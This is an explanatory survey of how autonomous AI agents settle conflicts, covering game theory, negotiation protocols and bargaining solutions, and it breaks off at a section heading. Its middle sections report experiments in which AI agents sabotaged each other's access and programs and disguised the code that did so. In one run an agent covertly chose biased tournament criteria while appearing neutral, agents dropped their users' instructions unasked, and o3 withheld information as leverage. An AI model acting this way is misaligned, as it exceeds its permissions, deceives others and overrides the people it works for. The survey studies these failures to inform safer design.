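# Conflict resolution among autonomous AI agents: negotiation, arbitration and hierarchical control compared

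## What conflict between AI agents is, and how a settlement is judged

Conflict resolution among autonomous AI agents means settling incompatible aims or actions between AI systems that share an environment. The systems may work for different people, or for one organisation that has given them conflicting instructions, and they may compete for computing time, money, files, bandwidth or the right to make a decision. They can negotiate an agreement, have the matter decided by a neutral third party or a fixed rule, or follow a superior's order. Economists and computer scientists studied all of these procedures long before language models existed. Much of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide.

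### Agents and principals

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on a shared environment. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use both terms in much this way in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, though they concede that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. An agent can also have several principals. Anthropic names three kinds for its Claude models: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its interface, and the end users. An agent with several principals may face incompatible instructions even before it meets another agent.

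Older software agents ran on beliefs, goals and plans that a programmer had written out. Agents built on language models instead use what the model learned in training, guided by prompts, memory and tools. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, call this learned knowledge a black box. The change matters for conflict because designers can sometimes prove how a bargaining strategy written as code will behave, but mostly have to test one written as a prompt. Other agents learn through multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents train by trial, error and reward in a shared environment.

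### Conflict of interest and miscoordination

Agents with the same goal can still fail to reach it together, which Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination. To demonstrate it, they fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, now a very old model. One copy learned American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Agents that learned together may also share a convention that other agents don't know, so researchers test them in cross-play, with partners they did not train with.

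Communication can largely solve miscoordination. If all the agents want the same outcome, one can announce what it will do and the others can plan around it, because no agent has a reason to lie. This requires identical preferences, not just similar ones. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win have symmetric goals but conflicting interests. Either may use an announcement to gain an advantage, so the other has good reason to doubt it. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating, but warn that greater capability can make the outcomes of conflict worse.

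Conflicts of interest arise in two main ways, according to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026): agents with separate goals compete for the same limited resource, or an agent's goal conflicts with the rules of the platform on which it works. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the first kind, a power-grid simulation from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which one agent had to cut costs and another had to keep reserves for emergencies. Both controlled the same batteries and diesel generators. At the nineteenth hour of the simulated day, the cost agent requested running the generators at 0.6 megawatts and discharging the batteries at about 0.34, while the reserve agent requested turning the generators off and charging the batteries at about 0.34. The midpoint of the two requests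 would run the generators at 0.3 megawatts and leave the batteries idle, which does not clearly serve either goal. A single utility could own both agents, so a conflict of interest can arise even between agents with the same owner if their goals conflict.

A social dilemma is a conflict in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off when none cooperates. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. One such assistant is convenient, but if everybody has one, nobody can book. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, uses four standard social dilemmas from game theory, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

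The word "conflict" has a narrow and a wide sense. Hammond and colleagues use it only for bad outcomes, those in which agents with partly different goals could have made at least one of them better off without making the others worse off. Network engineers use it for incompatible decisions, whatever the outcome. A comparison of ways to settle conflicts needs the wider sense, because under the narrow one a well-settled conflict would not count as a conflict.

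### Five types of conflict

Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, sort conflicts by how the agents' actions collide. Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper circulated in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. They may change or replace the version of 10 June 2026, which expires on 12 December 2026. In this field, an "intent" is an operational goal that an owner has given to an agent.

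| Type | What collides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | Two demands that no plan can satisfy together | One intent caps a radio cell's throughput at 5 Mbps and another requires at least 8 Mbps on the same cell |
| Soft contradiction | Two demands that pull against each other, though both may turn out to be possible | One agent needs a minimum of bandwidth while another must keep costs under a ceiling |
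| Action and ordering conflict | Two actions on one object, with a result that depends on which comes first | Two agents rewrite the same configuration file and only the later version survives |
| Impact-level conflict | Actions on different objects, where the effect of one defeats the aim of the other | One agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage and a power-saving feature cancels the gain |
| Intent against fixed policy | An agent's goal and a standing rule or setting that has no agent behind it | An agent's new traffic policy runs into a configuration that an engineer set by hand |

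According to the draft, soft contradictions are the most common type in operation and include competition for a limited resource such as computing time. Impact-level conflicts are the hardest, because nothing in either agent's instructions looks wrong and the trouble appears only in the running system. In *Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination*, slides for a 2026 meeting in Vienna, Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) treat whether a conflict can be seen before the system runs as more important than its type when choosing a remedy. A checker that compares plans in advance will catch most hard contradictions, ordering conflicts and clashes with fixed policy, but it will miss many of the soft and impact-level conflicts that dominate live operation.

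This taxonomy classifies conflicts without considering the agents' motives. Two agents with the same goal can still overwrite each other's file, and a queue then solves the problem permanently. But if each agent gains by writing last, the agents will compete for places in the queue instead. The type of collision is therefore separate from whether the agents have a conflict of interest, and a procedure that handles one may fail to handle the other.

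### Who holds the decision

In negotiation the parties hold the decision themselves. They exchange offers, and no settlement binds an agent until that agent accepts it.

In arbitration, the decision passes to a rule or to an arbiter, a neutral third party whose decision binds the agents. Iyer and Huhns (2009), in *Negotiation criteria for multiagent resource allocation*, count an auctioneer as an arbiter, and on that view auctions and pricing rules are also forms of arbitration. A mediator has less power. A proposing mediator suggests settlements that the agents may refuse. A delegated mediator follows a plan published in advance and acts for every agent that chooses to hand it the decision.

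In a hierarchy, a superior settles the conflict. Among AI agents, the superior is often an orchestrator, an agent with authority to assign work to other agents and overrule them, but a fixed order of priority can also settle conflicts. Unlike an arbiter, an orchestrator need not be neutral. It usually has its own task to finish and uses the conflicting agents to finish it.

These categories overlap in working systems. One procedure that Poudel and colleagues built for the power grid is a plain program that averages the agents' requests, giving more weight to agents that have been more flexible, and sends the average back for another round. If the agents keep refusing for ten rounds, the last average stands, so the program starts as a mediator that proposes terms and ends as an arbiter. Terminology also varies. Janz and colleagues use "imperative arbitration" to describe a coordinator settling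 the matter by priority or override, which is closer to hierarchy.

### A running example: ten machine-hours

Suppose two agents, A and B, want time on one machine that has 10 free hours. A values every hour at 6. B values each of its first 4 hours at 10 and every later hour at 2, perhaps because it has one short urgent job and some work that can wait. The disagreement point is what each agent gets if they reach no settlement. Here neither would get the machine, so it is 0 for both. An agent's reservation value is the value of the worst deal it would still accept, which is also 0 for both.

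If B receives *b* of the 10 hours, A receives 10 − *b*. When *b* is at most 4, the two agents' values add up to 10*b* + 6(10 − *b*) = 60 + 4*b*, which rises with *b*. Above 4 hours, the sum is 40 + 2(*b* − 4) + 6(10 − *b*) = 92 − 4*b*, which falls as *b* rises. The highest total is therefore 76, with 6 hours for A and 4 for B.

| Hours to A | Hours to B | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
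| 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 6 | 4 | 36 | 40 | 76 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 42 | 72 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 52 | 52 |

An equal split yields 72. It wastes 4, because B's fifth hour is worth 2 to B and would be worth 6 to A.

The arithmetic is easy for anyone who can see both sets of values. In practice, those values are private information, meaning that each agent knows its own but the others cannot check them. B can say that all ten hours are urgent, and A cannot verify the claim.

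Game theorists predict behaviour in such a situation by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In one example, each agent names the hours it wants, and both get nothing if the demands total more than 10. Demands of 6 and 4 form an equilibrium, as do demands of 9 and 1, because an agent that asks for more breaks the deal and one that asks for less gets fewer hours. An equilibrium can also be bad for both agents. If each demands all 10 hours, both get nothing, and neither can gain by lowering its demand alone.

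### Tests of a settlement

In *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments*, Kraus (2001) asks for whom a negotiation is successful, since each agent counts only its own gains and losses. Researchers use several tests to answer this question, and they do not always give the same result.

Efficiency can mean the highest total, which is 76 in the example, or it can mean Pareto efficiency, where no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. The second is a much weaker test. In an example from Iyer and Huhns, 100 apples are worth $1 each to one agent and $2 each to another. The highest total gives every apple to the second agent, but any division that hands out all the apples is Pareto-efficient. The equal split of machine-hours is also Pareto-efficient, despite its lower total. It no longer is if the agents can make side payments, which are transfers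 of money or utility from one agent to another as part of a settlement. A can buy B's fifth hour for 4, which leaves A with 36 − 4 = 32 instead of 30 and B with 40 + 4 = 44 instead of 42. Kraus still prefers protocols that need no money, because maintaining a payment system takes resources.

Iyer and Huhns call a division fair if each of *n* agents receives at least 1/*n* of the whole by its own valuation. Giving A 6 hours and B 4 is fair, because A gets 36 out of a possible 60 and B gets 40 out of a possible 52. Envy-freeness is stricter, since each agent must value its own share at least as much as any other. The same division is not envy-free, because B values A's 6 hours at 44 and its own 4 at only 40. If A paid B between 2 and 6, neither would envy the other.

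A rule is incentive compatible if reporting the truth is each agent's best strategy. A rule that gives each hour, for free, to the agent that reports the higher value for it is not incentive compatible. If both agents are honest, B gets four hours, worth 40 in total. If B claims a value of 10 for every hour and A stays honest, B gets all ten hours, worth 52, and A gets nothing. The rule produces the highest total value when both agents are honest, but an agent can gain by lying while the other is honest. Iyer and Huhns distinguish a strong form of incentive compatibility, in which truth is best whatever the others do, from a weaker form, in which honesty is an equilibrium.

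Agents' willingness to take part depends on whether a rule is individually rational, meaning it leaves no agent worse off than at its disagreement point. If every agent's disagreement point is 0, any division passes this test. If walking away would give A a rented machine elsewhere worth 32 to it, the equal split fails, because it gives A only 30. A superior can impose such a split on agents it controls, but agents with separate principals can leave.

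The remaining tests concern the procedure more than the result. An equal split needs no information about anyone's values, but in the example its total is 4 short of 76. Reaching 76 takes some knowledge of what the hours are worth to each agent, and the agents may have reasons to withhold it. Even a rule that rewards honesty can expose an agent's values to rivals who will use them next time. Speed can matter more than information or privacy. If bargaining uses up a single machine-hour, the best total from the remaining nine is 70, which is less than an immediate equal split would have given. Iyer and Huhns cite a result that the communication required rises with the square of the number of agents if it depends on the pairs of agents, and exponentially if it depends on the possible subgroups.

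Besides misreporting their values, agents can manipulate a settlement by colluding against the others or making threats. The third party may also be biased, and Iyer and Huhns consider it impossible to rule this out with certainty. Their partial remedy is to make the procedure verifiable, so that any agent that runs it again should get the same division.

Iyer and Huhns knew of no procedure that was envy-free, efficient and truthful and also gave every agent an equal gain by its own valuation. They advise designers to rank their criteria before choosing a procedure. For perishable goods such as fruit or flowers, they rank speed first, then truthful bidding, freedom from envy and efficiency. Machine-hours are perishable too, but an operator with an expensive machine and jobs that can wait might well reverse that order.

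## What agents do when no procedure for settling conflict exists

Agents often meet without a procedure for settling conflicts because nobody expected them to meet. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on such a case, inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real deployments.

### A turf war over one backend

The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told them to migrate the same backend, the server side of an application, from Python to another language. The backend ran on a fourth machine. One copy was told to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. At first no copy knew that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 such episodes with each model.

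Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. While protecting their own work, the agents blocked each other's access to the shared machine, shut down each other's programs and disguised the code that did so.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. It ended in a truce if all the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter another way. The remaining episodes never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview settled within two hours.

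The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some episodes with the two Mythos models, one agent won by force before reversing the lockout and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

In many of the truces, the agents left written apologies in the code repository, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead invented a tournament, comparing the application's performance in each language and letting the winner keep the backend. In one of these episodes, the Rust agent expected to win and privately reasoned that the proposal was "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust,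 and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully when they lost and dropped their users' instructions.

The tournament stopped the sabotage, but an interested party had helped choose the criteria, and two of the three users lost what they had asked for without being consulted. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, therefore argues that agreement among agents should not count as proof that they have done their users' work. Asking a human takes longer, but it leaves the choice of language to the people who own the backend.

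Developers can't solve this just by making agents more stubborn, because an agent that never concedes will keep fighting. But if it concedes too easily, other agents can overrule its user. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson wants agents to keep to their assigned goal rather than adopt a group's, but not to pursue it so eagerly that they take extreme action.

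The experiment does not show how often such fights happen, because the researchers planted the conflict, gave the agents administrator rights and used only Claude models.

### Why rational parties fight when a deal would be cheaper

Political scientists face a similar puzzle about war. Fighting harms both sides, so both should prefer a deal that reflects the war's likely outcome. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that such deals exist under very broad conditions and asks what prevents rational leaders from reaching one.

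In the earlier example, each of ten machine-hours is worth 6 to A, while the first four hours B gets are worth 10 each to B and the rest 2. Suppose A and B fight over the machine, each has an even chance of winning, and the fight uses up two hours. The winner gets the remaining eight hours, which are worth 48 to either agent, so fighting is worth 24 to each on average. A would do equally well with 4 hours and no fight, and B with 2.4. Any division that gives A more than 4 hours and less than 7.6 is therefore better for both than fighting.

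Fearon offers three explanations for why rational parties might still fight. One is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose B's chance of winning may be either 50% or 90%, and only B knows which. At 90%, fighting is worth 43.2 to B, so it will refuse anything below 5.6 hours. A weak B would also claim to be strong, so A learns nothing from the claim. A can make a high offer or a low one:

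| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 hours | B accepts, and A gets 26.4 | B accepts, and A gets 26.4 |
| 2.4 hours | B accepts, and A gets 45.6 | B fights, and A gets 4.8 on average |

The low offer is better for A on average if A thinks the chance of facing a strong B is below about 47%. A perfectly rational A will then make the low offer and sometimes end up in a fight.

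Another explanation is that the parties cannot commit to a deal. Suppose A promises to hand the machine over after six hours. If nothing can make A keep that promise, B may prefer to fight at the start.

Agents may also fight because the stakes can't be divided. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because parties can usually compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. If the machine had to go to one agent for all ten hours, a coin toss would be worth 30 to A and 26 to B, which is more than the 24 each expects from fighting.

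Fearon sets aside two other kinds of explanation. Leaders may be irrational, or they may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm.

### Which explanation fits the turf war

Three agents each wanted the same backend in a different language. They could have drawn lots, and in some episodes they found their own way to pick a winner, so indivisible stakes explain the conflict less well than they first seem to. Fearon suspects that disputes between states often become indivisible because of domestic politics rather than the issue itself. The users' instructions may have had a similar effect, since each specified one language and gave the agent no second-best result to bargain for.

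An inability to commit to agreements could help explain the fighting, because no authority enforced them and an agent that stood down risked being locked out by another. But Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in nearly every episode under the same conditions, so the lack of enforcement cannot be the whole explanation.

Fearon's private-information explanation fits less well. The agents did not know each other's instructions, but an agent with orders to use Go had little to gain from hiding them. In many episodes that ended well, the agents explained what they had been trying to do. A clear reason to mislead appeared only later, when the Rust agent was choosing criteria for the tournament.

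The agents mistook conflicting instructions for hostility. None of the three explanations covers this mistake, because Fearon leaves out errors of judgement. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. The agents also resembled leaders who escape the harm their wars cause, since any damage to the backend fell on the users, but Anthropic did not test whether this affected their behaviour. If misreading motives is the main cause of the fights, warning agents that others may have different instructions could prevent many of them before any bargaining starts.

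### Unwilling or unable to cooperate

An agent that fails to cooperate may be unwilling to cooperate or bad at it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to separate the two in a game where agents lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model played for 20 rounds. Each had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held at the start. Agents could request and send pieces without penalty, and a sender kept its own copy. The researchers told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

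A simple program that always asked, always shared and submitted finished tasks at once completed 204 tasks on average. The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program made all the requests, any shortfall should come from agents not sharing. When a program did all the sharing, it should come from agents failing to ask for what they needed or to submit finished work. Results for five of the eight models, as a share of the 204 tasks, were:

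| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly when a program shared information on its behalf, so its weakness was sharing. About 39% of its recorded private thoughts contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the agent would have lost nothing by sharing it. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, shared information well but was poor at requesting it and submitting work.

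The method does not separate the two causes perfectly. o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests when nothing was automated, which does not look like unwillingness, but its score fell by two thirds when a program made the requests. It may have received more automatic requests than it could handle.

The diagnosis does not always predict the best remedy either. Both o3 and GPT-5-mini failed mainly at sharing. Paying the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece shared raised o3's output by 191% and GPT-5-mini's by 75%, while step-by-step instructions raised o3's by 83% and GPT-5-mini's by 99%. All these models date from 2025, so the scores matter less now than the method. An operator who sees agents withholding help should probably try both remedies before deciding that the agents are unwilling.

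### Coding agents that talk and still clash

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents that could message each other at any time. Each agent worked in its own copy of the same open-source program and had to add a different feature. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. The researchers merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. Across 652 tasks, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features.

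Messages reduced conflicts between the agents' edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Their edits did not conflict, but the combined code failed. Early planning helped agents avoid conflicting edits, which occurred in 29.4% of runs where the first message contained a plan and 51.5% of the other runs.

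The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent clearly announced what it was doing and the other disregarded it. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner could not check. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as unanswered questions.

The broken promises differ from Fearon's commitment problem because the agents gained nothing by breaking them, so penalties would probably help little. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents give their partners something they can check, such as the exact definition of a new function pasted into a message.

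In a smaller test with 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Newer models clash less, partly because they avoid shared work. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of code changes, many of which conflicted, and abandoned most. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files. A prompt that made one agent chief executive changed little.

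### Identical agents in one queue

Agents can also block each other without any hostility. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They soon began sending it automatic requests 30 times per second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Part of the explanation is a social dilemma. If the system picks requests at random, an agent that sends more requests gets a larger share of the accepted jobs. But if every agent does the same, the shares don't change and the system has more traffic to handle.

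Identical agents make the crowding worse, because copies of one model with similar instructions tend to choose the same action at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branches the same name. In a pricing experiment, sellers matched each other's prices to the penny without exchanging messages.

Suppose ten agents each choose one of ten time slots, and each slot can serve one agent. If they all reason alike and choose the same slot, only one is served. If they choose at random, about 6.5 are served on average. If each has a different number that assigns it a slot, all ten are served. More intelligence does not help if they all reach the same conclusion. The agents need something that differs between them, such as a number or a random delay.

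Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on common rules, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends building request limits and minimum waiting times into the system. These are probably safer for a crowded queue because they work even if the agents never communicate.

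## Negotiation: protocols, concession rules and bargaining theory

Request limits can stop agents from flooding a queue, but they don't settle how two agents that both want most of a machine's time should divide it. If the agents negotiate, they need a protocol, the rules about who may say what and when. An agent's strategy is how it chooses among the moves the protocol allows.

A protocol sets rules for the negotiation, such as requiring each agent to answer an offer before making its own, while a strategy is an agent's plan, such as giving up no more than half an hour at a time. An operator can enforce a protocol on agents it did not build by discarding messages that break the rules, but it can't enforce a strategy this way because each agent's principal chooses the strategy and usually keeps it secret. Designers therefore have to consider how a protocol performs when every agent uses its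 own best strategy.

### The Contract Net Protocol

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for a network of cooperating computers to divide up work without a central controller. The computer that hands out a task is the manager, and the one that does the task is the contractor. Any computer can take either role, or both at once for different tasks.

1. The manager announces the task. The announcement briefly describes the task, lists the conditions a bidder must meet, specifies what a bid must contain and sets a deadline.
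2. Each computer that meets the conditions ranks the task against others it has heard about. When it is idle, it can bid on the one it prefers.
3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract. It can do so before the deadline if a satisfactory bid arrives.
4. The contractor does the work, perhaps subcontracting parts of it, and reports the result.

Smith tested the protocol in a simulated network that mapped vehicle traffic. Some computers had sensors but little processing power, and others, the managers, had processing power but no sensors. Sensor computers worked best with the nearest manager, because communication was less reliable over long distances. Managers needed a variety of sensors spread across their area. Each sensor computer bid to the nearest manager it had heard from, and each manager picked a set of bidders that covered its area, so the match depended on both sides'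 choices.

If no computer bids on a task, the protocol lets the manager ask every computer to reply immediately, stating whether it is busy, is ineligible or ranks other tasks higher. The manager can use these replies to decide whether to wait or to loosen its conditions. Bids are binding, so a computer that bids on several tasks may win more than one and have to queue them. Smith considered letting winners refuse tasks, but this would have required at least one extra message per contract.

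Fixed message types like these could help language-model agents, which often leave each other's questions unanswered. Bădică and colleagues note that the ambiguity of natural language can cause misunderstandings that older formal languages were designed to prevent. They warn that developers who ignore the earlier research may waste effort on problems it has already addressed.

The Contract Net is less useful when interests conflict. Smith assumed the computers were cooperating, and the protocol has no price or penalty to discourage a selfish bidder from exaggerating its abilities. The protocol might find B another machine for its urgent job, which would end the dispute with A. If there is only one machine, the agents need a protocol for dividing it.

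### Alternating offers and monotonic concession

The simplest such protocol is alternating offers. One agent proposes a deal, and the other can accept it, make a counter-offer or walk away. If it makes a counter-offer, the first agent has the same three choices, and the talks continue until one agent accepts or walks away.

In the monotonic concession protocol, both agents make proposals at the same time. Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, credits the protocol's name to Rosenschein and Zlotkin's 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*, although the ideas are older. Each agent can propose any deal in the first round, but in later rounds it must either repeat its last proposal or concede by proposing a deal that the other agent likes better. They reach agreement when one agent proposes a deal that the other values at least as much as its own current proposal. If both proposals meet this condition,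 a coin toss decides between them. If neither agent concedes in a round, the negotiation fails and both get their disagreement point.

Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, points out two advantages of the monotonic concession protocol for a pair of agents. Negotiation always ends, because there are finitely many possible deals and neither agent can take back a concession. Each agent can also tell whether the other has conceded, because it only needs to know its own valuation of the new proposal.

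### Zeuthen's rule

The protocol does not determine who should concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that it should be the agent less willing to risk a breakdown. He measured an agent's willingness to take this risk as

(own utility from own offer − own utility from the other's offer) ÷ own utility from own offer.

The agent with the lower number concedes enough that the other agent must concede next. If the numbers are equal, both concede.

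Suppose A proposes 8 machine-hours for itself and 2 for B, while B proposes 3 for A and 7 for itself. A values its own offer at 48 and B's at 18, so A's risk is (48 − 18) ÷ 48 = 0.625. B values its own offer at 46 and A's at 20, so B's risk is (46 − 20) ÷ 46 = 0.565. B concedes because its risk is lower.

The game theorist John Harsanyi later gave this justification for the rule. A can accept B's offer and be sure of 18, or hold out for 48 and get nothing if B holds out too. Holding out is better for A as long as the chance that B will hold out is below 62.5%. B should hold out only if the chance that A will hold out is below 56.5%, so B has less reason to hold out.

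If the agents bargain in whole hours and follow the rule, the talks go like this:

| Round | A's offer (hours for A–B) | B's offer (hours for A–B) | A's risk | B's risk | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8–2 | 3–7 | 0.625 | 0.565 | B |
| 2 | 8–2 | 4–6 | 0.500 | 0.545 | A |
| 3 | 7–3 | 4–6 | 0.429 | 0.318 | B |
| 4 | 7–3 | 5–5 | 0.286 | 0.286 | Both |
| 5 | 6–4 | 6–4 | | | Agreement |

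The agents reach the division with the highest total value, 76, but the rule isn't designed to maximize the total. As Endriss explains, comparing risks amounts to comparing the product of the two agents' utilities under each offer. A's first offer has a product of 48 × 20 = 960 and B's has 18 × 46 = 828. The agent whose offer has the lower product always concedes, so the agents reach the deal with the highest product.

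Following Zeuthen's rule is almost a Nash equilibrium, but an agent can sometimes gain by refusing to concede at the last step. Suppose the machine's operator does not allow a 6–4 split. When the offers are 7–3 and 5–5, both agents should concede under the rule. If they do, they swap offers, and a coin toss gives each of them 36 on average. But an agent that holds out while the other concedes gets 42, and if both hold out, they get nothing. There is an equilibrium in which each agent concedes at random with probability 5/6, but the talks then fail about once in 36 times.

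Rosenschein and Zlotkin's one-step protocol avoids this problem. Each agent submits one proposal, and the proposal with the higher product of the two agents' utilities wins. The best strategy is to propose the deal with the highest product, so both agents propose 6–4. But somebody has to know both agents' utilities to calculate the products, and agents that follow Zeuthen's rule need the same information to compare their risks. An agent may gain by lying about its utilities.

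### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, ignored the sequence of offers and asked what properties a reasonable deal between two rational agents should have. He assumed that the agents have equal bargaining skill and know each other's preferences. In modern terms, he required four properties, which economists call axioms:

- Efficiency: no other possible deal is better for both agents.
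- Symmetry: if the possible deals look the same from both sides, the agents get equal utility.
- Scale invariance: measuring an agent's utility in different units does not change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing deals that the agents would not have chosen does not change the deal.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. The agents should choose the deal that maximises

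(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>),

where *u* is an agent's utility from the deal and *d* is its utility at the disagreement point.

In the machine-hours example, both disagreement points are 0. If B gets *b* hours and *b* is at most 4, the product is 6(10 − *b*) × 10*b* = 60*b*(10 − *b*), which rises until *b* reaches 4. Above 4 hours, the product is 6(10 − *b*) × (32 + 2*b*), which falls as *b* increases. The maximum is 36 × 40 = 1,440, with 6 hours for A and 4 for B. If the agents can make side payments, they can divide the total of 76 freely. Nash's solution then gives each a profit of 38, so B pays A 2.

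The proof first rescales utilities so that the deal with the highest product is worth 1 to each agent, which scale invariance permits. In the example, this means dividing A's utilities by 36 and B's by 40. No deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small chance and otherwise gave (1, 1) would have a product above 1, but 1 is the highest product possible. All the real deals therefore fit within a larger, symmetrical set that also has no total above 2. Efficiency and symmetry require (1, 1) as the solution for this larger set. Removing the added deals does not change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the solution to the original problem.

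The gains don't have to be equal when there is no money. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine small items between them. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Each bundle as a whole is worth more to the man who receives it than to the one who gives it up, even though Jack values the ball less than Bill does. Trading one item at a time could miss such a deal, so agents can often do better by negotiating over several issues together.

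Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed axiom. If the machine's operator bans B from having more than 4 hours, B's best possible result falls from 52 to 40, but Nash's solution still gives B 4 hours. Some economists think B should get less in that case, and they prefer to give each agent the same fraction of its best possible result. Their rule would give B about 3.4 hours without the ban and 2.9 with it.

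### What patience is worth

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) shows how the result of bargaining depends on who makes the first offer and how much each agent loses from delay. Nash's solution does not depend on either. In Rubinstein's model, agents make alternating offers with no limit on the number of rounds, and a discount factor represents each agent's patience. If an agent's factor is 0.9, a deal in the next round is worth 90% as much to that agent as the same deal now.

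Let *x* be A's share of the total when A makes the offer, and *y* be B's share when B makes it. If B rejects A's offer, B can make its own offer one round later and get *y*, which is now worth only *d*<sub>B</sub>*y*, where *d*<sub>B</sub> is B's discount factor. A therefore has to offer B exactly that much, and keeps *x* = 1 − *d*<sub>B</sub>*y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − *d*<sub>A</sub>*x*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

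*x* = (1 − *d*<sub>B</sub>) ÷ (1 − *d*<sub>A</sub>*d*<sub>B</sub>).

If A makes the first offer and the agents are dividing the total of 76, they get:

| A's discount factor | B's discount factor | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 38.2 | 37.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 54.3 | 21.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 27.1 | 48.9 |

Making the first offer gives an agent a small advantage when both agents are patient, but being more patient than the other agent gives it a large one. If they are equally patient, the split approaches the Nash solution of 38 each as the time between offers shrinks towards zero.

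The result depends on how delay reduces the agents' payoffs. In another version of Rubinstein's model, each agent loses a fixed amount per round instead of discounting the future. If A makes the first offer, it gets all 76 when it loses 1 per round and B loses 2, but only 1 when those losses are swapped. A tiny difference in losses can therefore change who gets nearly everything, which is probably a reason not to rely on this version when designing agents.

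In Rubinstein's bargaining model, agents always agree in the first round. They know each other's values and discount factors, so they can work out where the talks would lead and have no reason to wait. The solution is a perfect equilibrium, so agents never believe a threat that the other would not want to carry out when the time came. Real agents usually don't know each other's values and discount factors, so they have to concede without knowing how far the other will go.

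### Conceding against the clock

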